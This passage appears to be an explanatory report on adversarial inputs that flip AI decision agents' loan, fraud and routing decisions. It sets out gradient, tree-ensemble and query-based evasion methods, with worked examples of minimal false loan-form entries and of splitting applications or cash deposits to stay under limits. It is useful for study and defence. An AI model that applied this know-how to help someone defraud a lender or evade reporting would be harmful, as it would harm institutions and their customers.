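# Adversarial inputs that make AI decision agents produce wrong risk scores, policy decisions and routing

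## What is an AI decision agent, and when is its output wrong?

An AI decision agent is software that uses a learned model to score, approve, refuse or route a case, and then acts on the result. Lenders use such agents on loan applications, payment companies on card transactions, and support desks on incoming tickets. Engineers fit a learned model to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. This lets it handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it also means that nobody has a list of the inputs it gets wrong. Some people have reason to look for those inputs. A fraudster wants a purchase on a stolen card to look ordinary, and a customer wants a routine complaint to land in the urgent queue. An *adversarial input* is one that someone has crafted so that the model's output is wrong in a way they want.

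The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "agent" more broadly than this report does. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, it applies the word to programs that interact with their environment and take self-directed actions toward a goal someone else has set. A decision agent is a more limited case because it can only pick from a short list of actions, but those actions can move money out of an account or deny a customer a loan.

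### One loan application, from form to decision

A hypothetical lender uses an AI agent to process loan applications. An applicant fills in a form with her income, employment status, existing debts and the amount she wants. She also uploads a payslip and some bank statements, and writes a few lines about what the money is for. The agent first turns this information into features, the values that the model takes as input. Software extracts figures from the documents, and a second model may assign the free text to a category.

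The learned model then turns the features into a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is, in this case that she fails to repay. The lender has chosen a *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes from approve to decline. A cautious lender chooses two thresholds and sends applications that score between them to a loan officer. Fixed policy rules, such as no loans to minors and no loans above a set share of income, apply whatever the score. The agent approves the loan, declines it or refers it to a person, and if it approves the loan, it releases the money.

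A payment check has the same parts, and so does a ticket router, a classifier that decides which model, team or process handles a request. The entries below are illustrative.

| Stage | Loan application | Card payment | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Form fields, documents, stated purpose | Amount, merchant, device, time | Subject line, message, attachments |
| Output of the learned model | Risk of default | Risk of fraud | A probability for each queue |
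| Cut-off | Score at which the lender declines | Score at which the processor blocks | Highest probability wins, unless it is too low |
| Fixed rules | Minimum age, cap relative to income | Spending limit | Legal threats always go to a person |
| Outcome | Approve, refuse, review | Pass, block, ask the cardholder | A queue, or a human dispatcher |

Each column has a *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one outcome to another. The router has many outcomes and therefore many boundaries, so a sender has more than one way to benefit from a mistake.

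Pushing the model's score across the threshold does not always change what the agent does. An applicant with a falsely low risk score is still subject to the income cap. In *FRAME*, a method for rating the risk of attacks on machine learning, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) criticize most evaluations for ignoring the system around the model and whether a given attacker could carry out the attack. The criticism is fair, but the surrounding system gives less protection when it depends on the same inputs as the model. A false income figure, for example, lowers the risk score and also satisfies the cap.

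Human review is the other safeguard. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that refers uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases, so the referral step did intercept some attacks. But the count excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because it would not have referred them to the analysts.

### Attacks at the time of use

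*Evasion* means manipulating the input to a trained model at the time of use, whereas *poisoning* means tampering with the data or process the model learns from. This report covers evasion because it is the attack open to someone whose only contact with the lender is the application form.

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows none of these and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. An ordinary loan applicant is limited to black-box attacks with very few tries, while a data scientist who works for the lender may be able to carry out a white-box attack. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. Some attackers have partial knowledge, which matters in finance, among other fields, because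 an attacker may know how a lender turns raw records into features without knowing what the model does with them.

*Input threats*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, also distinguishes untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong output, from targeted attacks, which seek a particular one. The two are the same for a yes-or-no decision, which has only one wrong output, but they differ for a router with ten queues. One sender might want to reach the refunds team, while another only wants to avoid the fraud team.

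The usual formal definition of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, set it out as follows. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* its true label, meaning the correct answer for *x*. Then *x′* is an adversarial example if

‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

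The first condition keeps the altered input within a small distance ε of the original. The second makes the model's answer wrong, assuming that *y* is still the right answer after the change. That assumption is safe for photographs, because a photo of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat.

With tabular data, a small change to the input can change the correct decision, so a flipped decision does not by itself show that the model is wrong. The review gives two examples. In one, a fraudster changes a transaction from 100 euros to 101 and a fraud detector lets it through. The payment is as fraudulent as before, so the new output is wrong. In the other, an applicant's employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed" and a lender's model switches from approval to refusal. This is the smallest possible change if we count altered fields, but the applicant is now a worse risk,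 so the refusal is right.

### Wrong by what standard?

The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the AI Act's article on accuracy and cybersecurity, lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks on high-risk systems. That clause does not define a mistake. A decision agent's output can be wrong relative to any of three standards, which work quite differently.

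One standard for judging a risk score is the true risk, which matters most to a lender but is the hardest to observe. A score is a probability, so if a borrower with an estimated 5% chance of default does default, that does not show the score was wrong. Only the outcomes of a large group of similar borrowers could show that, and they take months or years to arrive. The lender also never learns how the people it refused would have repaid.

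A decision is far easier to check against the written policy than against the actual risk. If the policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of their income, a clerk can test an approval against it on the same day. But the policy may be a poor guide to risk. An approval breaks the policy if the applicant earns slightly less than the written minimum, even if she would certainly repay and the approval is therefore correct about the risk.

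For a router, the standard is the intended route, which is the queue that the team's own instructions assign a ticket to. If nobody has written such instructions, the standard is what experienced staff would have done, and they may disagree.

Anyone who reports that an attack "worked" should therefore state the standard they used to judge the output wrong. The same applies to the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted cases in which the attack produces the wrong output it aims at. A tester who counted every flipped decision as a success would include the newly unemployed applicant and overstate the rate.

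Outputs can also be wrong without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unintended outputs from natural ones such as distribution shift, where new cases no longer resemble the model's training data. For example, a lender's model might misjudge every applicant after a recession.

### Four ways to turn a refusal into an approval

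Suppose the lender's agent would refuse the applicant today and she wants a different answer.

She could lie by editing her payslip to show a higher income. The model would then return the score that a person with that income deserves, which is correct for the input but wrong for her. Making the model more robust would not prevent this, but calling her employer might. Lies and model errors can also occur together. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. Each claimant was lying about their identity, and the lie could succeed only if the face-recognition model also made a mistake.

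She could instead get a better score without lying, by leaving out unfavorable facts or by changing her circumstances to look better on the form. Suppose past borrowers who listed a landline repaid more often, and the model gives this a lot of weight. If she gets a landline, her score improves but her ability to repay doesn't. A document check finds nothing, because every statement on the form is accurate. Here the fault does lie with the model, which gives too much weight to the landline.

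A third route is to add text without changing her circumstances or the facts she has declared. In the box about the loan's purpose, she adds a paragraph that has nothing to do with her finances and that a loan officer would skip. Any agent that reads text may be vulnerable, including one built on a typed decision model, which is a language model that returns probabilities over fixed answer options instead of writing text. OWASP reserves "evasion" for crafted data and uses "prompt injection" for input that contains manipulative instructions. The added paragraph could be either. In both cases the damage is the same, and the result is wrong if the irrelevant text changes the decision.

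The applicant could instead pay off her credit card. If that lowers her risk of default and the agent approves her as a result, this is not an attack, because her score changed with her actual risk. That holds even if she studied the lender's threshold beforehand and paid off the card only to get the loan.

### Gaming and improvement

Getting a landline and paying off a credit card look alike to a lender, because both are real changes a person makes to get a better score. Research on *strategic classification* is largely about how a decision-maker should handle such changes.

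*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that a student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home. If a school used this for admissions, parents would soon fill their attics with unread books. The paper calls this *gaming*, which means using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give a person an unintended advantage, so it does not cover dishonest methods such as forged payslips.

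The model is a game with two players. Jury, the decision-maker, publishes a classifier *f* that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, the person it classifies, sees *f* and may change his input from *x* to Δ(*x*), at a cost *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). His payoff is *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). Moving from −1 to +1 adds 2 to his payoff before the cost is subtracted, so he changes his input only if he can reach an accepted input at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) equals *h*(*x*), where *h* gives the correct answer for the *original* input. Jury moves first and should choose the classifier that gives it the highest payoff after Contestant responds.

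*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example of such a rule. People with a value of 50 or more are qualified, so a cut-off of 50 would be perfect if nobody could change their value. If people can raise their value slightly, the decision-maker can restore perfect accuracy by publishing a cut-off of 52. But qualified people with values between 50 and 52 must then make an effort to be accepted, because unqualified people could otherwise game the cut-off.

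For many features, Hardt and colleagues study separable costs, which have the form *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In the simplest example, a household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 pays for the extra books. They prove that with separable costs, Jury loses nothing by using a threshold on *c*₂, which measures how expensive a position is to reach. Jury learns nothing from a detail that anyone can change for free. Their algorithm efficiently finds the best threshold from labelled examples. Without the restriction on costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

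They tried this on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that features such as follower numbers were ten times as hard to alter as features such as word count. Their classifier beat a standard one (a linear support vector machine) even when the simulated spammers altered their features only a little, and even when the algorithm's estimates of how hard features were to alter were somewhat wrong. Its tolerance for wrong estimates matters to a lender, who can only guess how hard it is for a borrower to change a field. However, they simulated the spammers' reactions from the assumed difficulty figures rather than observing actual spammers, and they call those figures "rather arbitrary".

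Hardt and colleagues argue that a lender can't rely on keeping its rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also makes it harder for the lender to know what applicants are responding to. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, and its results indicate that assuming they respond to the true rule can mislead the decision-maker.

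A more basic objection is that the model counts as an error every unqualified person who changes and gets accepted, because Jury's payoff depends on the original input. This includes someone who clears her debts and becomes a good borrower. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) instead call a change improvement if it causes the true outcome to get better, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome.

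Their example is a software company that favours applicants with many open-source contributions. An applicant who hears of this contributes more. She has improved if contributing makes people better programmers, but she has only gamed the filter if good programmers simply tend to contribute. The company may not be able to tell from its records which has happened.

Miller and colleagues show that a lending rule can encourage applicants to improve their finances even when it relies on a symptom of good finances rather than a cause of repayment. Using only causal features is therefore not quite the right test for avoiding gaming, because applicants' behavior also depends on how hard each option is. Suppose a lender looks only at the month-end bank balance, which doesn't itself cause repayment. An applicant can raise it by borrowing from a friend for a day or by spending less. If spending less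 is easier for her, the rule pushes her toward better finances.

They also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which way causation runs between the variables, because any reliable method for the first could be used to do the second. Observational data alone do not in general settle the direction of causation, but experiments can. The lender could help a random group of borrowers pay down their cards and see whether they default less. Without an experiment, it has to make assumptions about causation. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) makes the same point about learning under strategic behaviour more generally.

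Calling behavior "gaming" also usually reflects the operator's point of view, as Miller and colleagues concede. They cite an argument that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system classifies them, whether or not the underlying outcome improves. For example, an applicant whom a crude model has underrated might feel justified in using her landline to change her classification.

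Tests of a decision agent give firmer evidence of error when the attack leaves the applicant's real circumstances unchanged. Adding an irrelevant paragraph or falsifying a payslip does not alter the applicant's finances, so the correct decision stays the same and any change in the agent's decision is an error. When a tester changes a real circumstance, the correct decision may change too. For example, if a tester lowers an applicant's card debt in a test file and the refusal becomes an approval, the model may have a weakness or may be working properly.

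## Why can a small change to an input flip a decision?

A small change to an input can flip a decision because the agent compares a risk score with a threshold. The score can fall gradually from 31% to 20%, but the agent declines the applicant until the score crosses the threshold, then approves. An applicant close to the threshold therefore needs only a small change. Its size depends on which inputs affect the score most and which of those the applicant can alter.

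### A scorecard with three inputs

Suppose a lender computes

*z* = −2.0 + 4*d* − 0.5*y* + 0.3*q*,

where *d* is the size of the loan divided by annual income, *y* is years in the current job, and *q* is the number of times that other lenders have recently checked the applicant's credit file. The result *z* is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of default. The lender approves if *p* is below 20%, which means *z* below ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386.

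The applicant earns $50,000 and wants to borrow $20,000, so *d* = 0.40. She has been in her job for two years and has two recent enquiries on file. That gives *z* = −2.0 + 1.6 − 1.0 + 0.6 = −0.8. Her default probability is therefore 31%, and the agent declines her. To get the loan, she has to lower *z* by 0.586.

| What the application shows | *d* | *y* | *q* | *z* | Default probability | Decision |
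|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.400 | 2 | 2 | −0.80 | 31.0% | Decline |
| Income overstated by 58% | 0.253 | 2 | 2 | −1.39 | 20.0% | Approve, just |
| One extra year in the job | 0.400 | 3 | 2 | −1.30 | 21.4% | Decline |
| One extra year, income overstated by 6% | 0.377 | 3 | 2 | −1.39 | 19.9% | Approve |
| The truth, once both enquiries have expired | 0.400 | 2 | 0 | −1.40 | 19.8% | Approve |

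If she lies about income alone, she has to claim about $79,000, which a payslip would contradict. If she also claims one more year in her job, $53,000 is enough. Neither lie makes her more likely to repay, so if the scorecard was originally right about her, the lender has taken on a 31% risk that it believes is just under 20%.

The second lie is much smaller because of the weights. Each extra year in the job lowers *z* by 0.5, and she would have to overstate her income by 45% to get the same effect. Claiming two extra years would be enough without any lie about income. A lender that checks payslips but not the job's start date would miss the smaller lie.

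In the last row of the table, she tells the truth but waits a few months until the enquiries no longer count as recent. The agent then approves her even if her finances haven't changed. She could also ask for about $12,660 instead of $20,000. With her true income, this gives the same *d*, and so the same score, as the 58% lie, but a smaller loan really is easier to repay.

### How far away is the boundary?

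For a model that adds up weighted inputs, geometry gives the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. Let *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights and the agent declines when *f*(*x*) is positive. On the scorecard, *f*(*x*) is *z* + 1.386. The decision boundary is the flat surface where *f*(*x*) = 0, and its distance from an applicant *x* is

|*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖₂,

where ‖*w*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also give the shortest change that reaches the boundary:

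*r* = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖₂².

For the applicant, the distance is 0.586/4.04 = 0.145. The shortest change lowers *d* by 0.144, adds a week to her time in the job and removes about a hundredth of an enquiry. This would be a poor guide for someone trying to cheat, because she would have to overstate her income by 56%, nearly as much as before, and a credit file can't show 1.99 enquiries.

The formula goes wrong because it treats a change of 1 in *d* as equal to a change of one year in *y*. Rescaling the inputs helps. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) rescaled every continuous input to run from 0 to 1 before attacking credit models trained on records from the US platform Lending Club. Suppose the lender does the same, and that before rescaling *d* ranges from 0 to 1 while *y* and *q* range from 0 to 10. The weights become 4, −5 and 3,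 and the shortest change is now a 13% overstatement of income, seven extra months in the job and a third of an enquiry fewer.

The measured distance to a credit model's decision boundary can change with the units, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that such distances measure only numerical closeness. A reported distance therefore means little without its units, and the most useful unit would be the money or effort the applicant needs to make each change.

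### Many small changes add up

With three inputs, at least one has to change noticeably to flip the decision, but with many inputs, small changes can add up to the same effect. Take a model with 100 inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1 and each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every input by 0.06 in the direction that lowers *z*, then *z* falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.6. This is slightly more than the applicant needs, and each input has moved by only 6% of its range.

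If the same 100 changes went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) would be only 0.06. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can therefore flip the decision of a model that random errors barely affect.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With *n* inputs, an average weight of size *m* and a change of ε to each input, the total can shift by up to ε*mn*. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested a logistic regression, the same type of model as the scorecard, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

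They also trained neural networks on randomly altered digits, which gave little or no protection. Those networks got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network with ordinary training. Training on attacked digits brought the error down to 17.9%.

A short loan form gives an applicant few inputs to adjust. But an agent may derive dozens of features from one bank statement, so a single false entry can change many of them at once.

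It is less clear whether this arithmetic also explains why neural networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build most networks to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were markedly less linear in the direction of such attacks than in random directions, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. Adding up small changes fully explains why linear models are vulnerable. It also gives an attacker a good first guess against a neural network, but it can't be the whole reason the guess works.

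### Following the gradient: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool

In a neural network, the effect of each input on the output depends on the current input values. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input moves away from its current value. Attackers who know the model's internals can compute the gradient, and those who don't may be able to use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that they control.

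The formulas below use the loss *L*(*x*, *y*), which is large when the model's output is far from the correct label *y*. (Earlier, *y* stood for years in a job.) For an applicant who would default, raising the loss means lowering her risk score.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

The attack moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For logistic regression, no other change within the same limit per input changes the score more. The absolute values of the rescaled scorecard's weights add up to 12, so the applicant needs ε = 0.586/12, or 4.9% of each input's range. That means adding about six months to the time in the job, removing half an enquiry and overstating income by 14%.

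**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats a smaller step and recomputes the gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point if a step leaves the permitted region. Repeating the step helps when the boundary is curved. On a linear scorecard the gradient always points the same way, so with enough steps PGD ends up where FGSM does. As expected, the logistic regression that Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked did equally badly under both.

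Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) make the case for PGD as a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better. But they acknowledge that their restarts may have missed isolated, more damaging points, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a difficult test but has not been proven robust.

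**DeepFool** looks for the nearest boundary and needs no ε. It works as follows:

1. Replace the model with its linear approximation at the current input.
2. Use the shortest-change formula to jump to the boundary of that approximation.
3. Repeat from the new input until the model's decision flips.
4. Enlarge the total change slightly, by 2% in the original paper, so that the input lands beyond the boundary and not on it.

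On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool needed to change images by an average of 0.19% of their size, measured by the same straight-line norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool is greedy and can miss the smallest change that works, so the distance it reports is an upper limit on the true one. With several possible outcomes, as in a router, it estimates the distance to each other outcome's boundary and moves the input toward the closest one. A sender can use this to get a ticket out of its current queue, but the ticket may end up in another queue the sender doesn't want.

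All three methods can change any field, including an applicant's age, unless someone restricts them. Niewzwaag and colleagues did this by setting the gradient to zero for every field that an applicant couldn't plausibly alter.

### Tree ensembles have no slope to follow

Many scoring systems use tree ensembles instead of neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant has spent less than three years in her job, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees and compares the total with a threshold. Changing her answer from 2.1 years to 2.2 usually leaves the total unchanged. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM can't use it to choose which way to change the input.

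This gives much less protection than it seems to. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) starts from the fact that the trees' thresholds divide each input's range into a limited number of intervals. If the thresholds for years in the job are three, five and ten, there are only four intervals, and every value within an interval has the same effect on the score. An attacker only has to choose an interval for each input, and the smallest change that reaches it is always to the edge nearest the true value.

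Finding the best combination is then a puzzle for a standard optimization program. Kantchelian and colleagues gave the program one yes-or-no variable for each question and asked it for the smallest change that satisfies three conditions:

- The answers about any one input must agree with each other, since someone with less than three years in the job also has less than five.
- Exactly one leaf in each tree is active.
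- The sum of the active leaves falls on the other side of the threshold.

In the worst case this problem is NP-complete, so no method is fast on every ensemble unless P = NP. The program still found the optimal changes for ensembles produced by ordinary training, which were not the worst case. It can also weight changes to each input differently and enforce rules such as "the applicant ticks exactly one of these boxes". A faster, approximate method tries every possible change to a single input, keeps the one that moves the total furthest, and repeats until the decision flips.

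One experiment measured how small a change could flip the decisions of models that told handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and random forest were as accurate as a neural network, with error rates of 0.25% or less. Yet they flipped after smaller changes than any of the other models, whether change was measured by the number of altered pixels, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance or the largest single change. This result is also hard to explain by linearity, because tree ensembles are extremely nonlinear.

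Tree models can be this brittle because many trees can split at the same threshold. Suppose 40 trees split at three years in the job, and each adds 0.025 less to the total if the applicant has reached that mark. Moving from 2.9 to 3.0 years then lowers the total by 1.0, while on the linear scorecard the same move changes the total by 0.05. The digit result doesn't show that tree-based credit models are more fragile than neural ones, because the test used 100 images from one task and allowed every pixel to change independently.

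Retraining only partly helped. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a hardened model on more than 11 million images of digits with up to 28 altered pixels. The model became very hard to fool by changing a few pixels a lot, but easier to fool under the other three measures. Similarly, a lender that hardens its trees against one large false entry could make them more sensitive to slight changes in many fields.

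### Where the training data give no guidance

A small change that moves an input across the decision boundary produces a wrong decision only if the model misclassifies inputs on the other side. There are good statistical reasons to expect such errors.

One reason is that past cases cover very little of the space of possible inputs. The Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used hold 396,030 loans with 28 features. Splitting each feature into just high and low gives 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million, so more than 99.8% of them contain no loan. Cases are also sparse at the extremes of individual features. The median annual income is $64,000 and the highest is $8.7 million, while one debt-to-income ratio is 9,999. Where there are no cases, the model's output is an unchecked extrapolation. Refused applicants get no loan to repay, so a lender's own records are sparsest on the refusal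 side of the decision boundary, where an attacker starts.

A model can also go wrong where data are plentiful, by relying on a feature that correlates with low risk but doesn't cause it, like the landline. Time in a job may be another such feature, if reliable people tend to stay in their jobs longer. The scorecard's weight of −0.5 per year is also far stronger than the effect in the Lending Club data, where 20.7% of borrowers with less than a year in their job failed to repay, against 18.4% of those with ten years or more. Niewzwaag and colleagues dropped the field because it predicted so little, so lying about it would probably have gained an applicant almost nothing even if they had kept it. Fields are dangerous when they predict well and are easy to change. Restricting a model to true causes of repayment would not solve this, because a higher income may well cause people to repay, but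 an applicant can falsely claim one without becoming more likely to repay.

Models can also be most confident where they have the least evidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common family of neural networks, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each outcome's score changes at a constant rate along the line, so the leading outcome's margin keeps growing and its probability approaches 100%. Under a mild condition on the network, this happens in almost every direction.

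The scorecard is a single linear piece and behaves the same way. If the applicant claims 20 years in her job, *z* drops to −9.8 and her default probability to about 0.006%. She could then ask for $100,000, twice her income, and her default probability would still be only 3%. This change is larger than those in the attacks above, but it defeats a safeguard that often works against them. An agent that refers uncertain cases to a loan officer won't refer this one, because the score is far from the threshold. Hein and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that can decline to answer.

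The theorem applies only to inputs without an upper limit, so a form that rejects impossible values removes much of the danger. The form would still accept 20 years in a job, which is an ordinary answer, but a fixed cap on loans relative to income would stop the $100,000 loan. The network can also be built differently. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the possible answers and proves that this class outweighs all the original ones far enough from the data. An agent could send such cases to a person. Tree ensembles don't become ever more confident, because their score stays constant once an input passes the last threshold the trees test, but that constant score is just as much a guess.

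### Fixed limits have boundaries too

A written rule has a boundary too, even though it isn't learned from data, and usually everyone knows exactly where that boundary is. US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set this limit in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A customer who wants to avoid a report can keep each payment just under the limit without having to compute a gradient.

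An agent that lets such a payment through without a report has applied the written policy correctly but failed to serve the limit's purpose. The usual remedy is to add payments together. Institutions must combine related transactions within one day, so two deposits of $6,000 on the same afternoon count as $12,000. But the rule doesn't combine a deposit made just before midnight with one made just after, and some of the institutions told GAO that they were unsure which transactions to combine.

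Changing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because customers can adjust their payments to stay below the new one. For certain money services businesses near the southwest border, the Treasury's financial-crime unit FinCEN has lowered the limit to $1,000 until March 1, 2027. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) explains that FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report payments that look designed to stay below $1,000, so it evidently expects customers to adapt. Elsewhere the limit may go up. A bill in the U.S. Congress would raise it to $30,000, and the Treasury is considering higher limits together with a less mechanical test based on how long the bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A new customer would find that test harder to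 get around, because a long history with a bank takes years to build, while splitting a deposit takes a minute.

The loan applicant can also split amounts. Suppose she asks two lenders with the same scorecard for $10,000 each. Then *d* is 0.20, *z* is −1.6 and her default probability is 17%, so both lenders approve and she gets the $20,000 that one lender had refused her. The enquiry count prevents this if the first lender's check is already on her file when the second lender looks, because *q* rises to 3 and *z* to −1.3, and the second lender declines. She can avoid this by applying to both lenders before either check appears on her file.

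## How can an outsider find the boundary without seeing the model?

An outsider can look for the boundary by submitting inputs, called *queries*, and observing the system's responses. The number of queries needed depends mostly on how much each response reveals. A few systems return a score, but many return only a decision. An attacker who can't query the target at all has to develop the attack on another model.

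### Scores give away the most

If the lender shows each applicant her default probability, an applicant can copy the whole scorecard from the previous section with four queries. She submits her true figures and gets 31.0%, which is a log-odds of −0.80. She then adds a year to her time in the job and gets 21.4%, or −1.30, so the weight per year is −0.5. She finds the weights of the other two inputs with one query each, then calculates the constant by subtraction. Rounding the answers to whole percentages would make little difference, because 31% and 21% still give a weight of −0.52.

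The same method works locally against a neural network. The attacker changes the inputs slightly, sees how the score moves, and uses that to estimate the gradient for an attack such as PGD. A typed decision model also produces probabilities, so it allows this kind of search if its operator passes them on.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argue in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that outsiders can rarely see a model's scores in real applications, and that the attacks to worry about are those that need only the final decision.

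### Ten decisions along one line

The applicant knows that the lender declines her at her true income of $50,000. Suppose she also knows that it would approve her at $100,000. She tries $75,000, halfway between, and the lender declines. She then tries $87,500 and the lender approves, so the boundary lies between those two amounts. Every query halves the remaining range. Ten queries shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original width, or about $49, and she learns that approval starts somewhere between $78,906 and $78,955.

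This method, bisection, uses no gradient, so it works on a tree ensemble as well as on a scorecard. If the decision switches several times between the two starting points, bisection still finds one of the crossings. But it searches only along the line between those points. Varying income alone leads to overstating it by 58%, when overstating it by 6% and adding one year in the job would also change the decision.

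### From one line to the cheapest change

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how to search all the features. Their attacker has one accepted input, one rejected input and a cost for changing each feature, and wants the cheapest input that the model will accept. For a linear model with numerical inputs, the method is:

1. Start from the rejected input and copy over the accepted input's values, one feature at a time, until the decision flips. The last feature copied must carry weight in the model.
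2. Bisect on that feature to get very close to the boundary, then step back from it by a known amount.
3. Change each other feature on its own until the decision flips. The size of the change gives that feature's weight relative to the first.
4. Divide each weight by the cost of changing the feature, and make the whole change in the feature with the highest ratio.

They proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and that the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest possible change. Yes-or-no features are harder, because even determining whether one can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. If every change counts equally, though, the attacker can still find a set with at most twice as many changes as necessary.

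Lowd and Meek tried the yes-or-no version on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer added and removed words and saw which messages got through. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst took almost 6.5 million. More than half of the attacks ended with at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first word that mattered (16% on one filter and 28% on the other).

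In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to models whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. They showed that an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary of such a model to find a change close to the smallest one that evades it.

Neural networks have no such simple regions, so later attacks search along the boundary in small steps. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original. It takes a random step sideways and then a small step toward the original, and keeps the new input only if the model still gets it wrong. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, it made an average of 1.2 million queries before it converged. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed about 44 passes through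 the network to find changes of similar size. The Boundary Attack can stop much earlier if the change only has to be small enough to go unnoticed.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got more out of each query by also using the steps that fail. Their attack bisects to a point *x* on the boundary and submits *B* slightly altered copies of it, initially 100. It then estimates the direction of the gradient as

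(1/*B*) Σ φ(*x* + δ*u*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ.

Here each *u*ᵢ is a random direction, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the altered copy and −1 if it doesn't. The attack moves in the direction of this average, moves back toward the original by bisection, and repeats. On a standard set of small photographs, about 70% of attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries while changing no pixel by more than 3% of its range. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Forcing one particular wrong answer took 2,000 to 5,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for any wrong answer. A sender should therefore find it harder to get a ticket into a chosen queue than out of its current one.

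These query counts come from images with thousands of pixel values, so they are poor estimates for a loan form. A form has fewer inputs and should need fewer queries, as Chen and colleagues conjecture. But its fields accept only certain values, so a search that relies on very fine steps can stall on a field such as the number of enquiries, which must be a whole number.

### Practising on a surrogate

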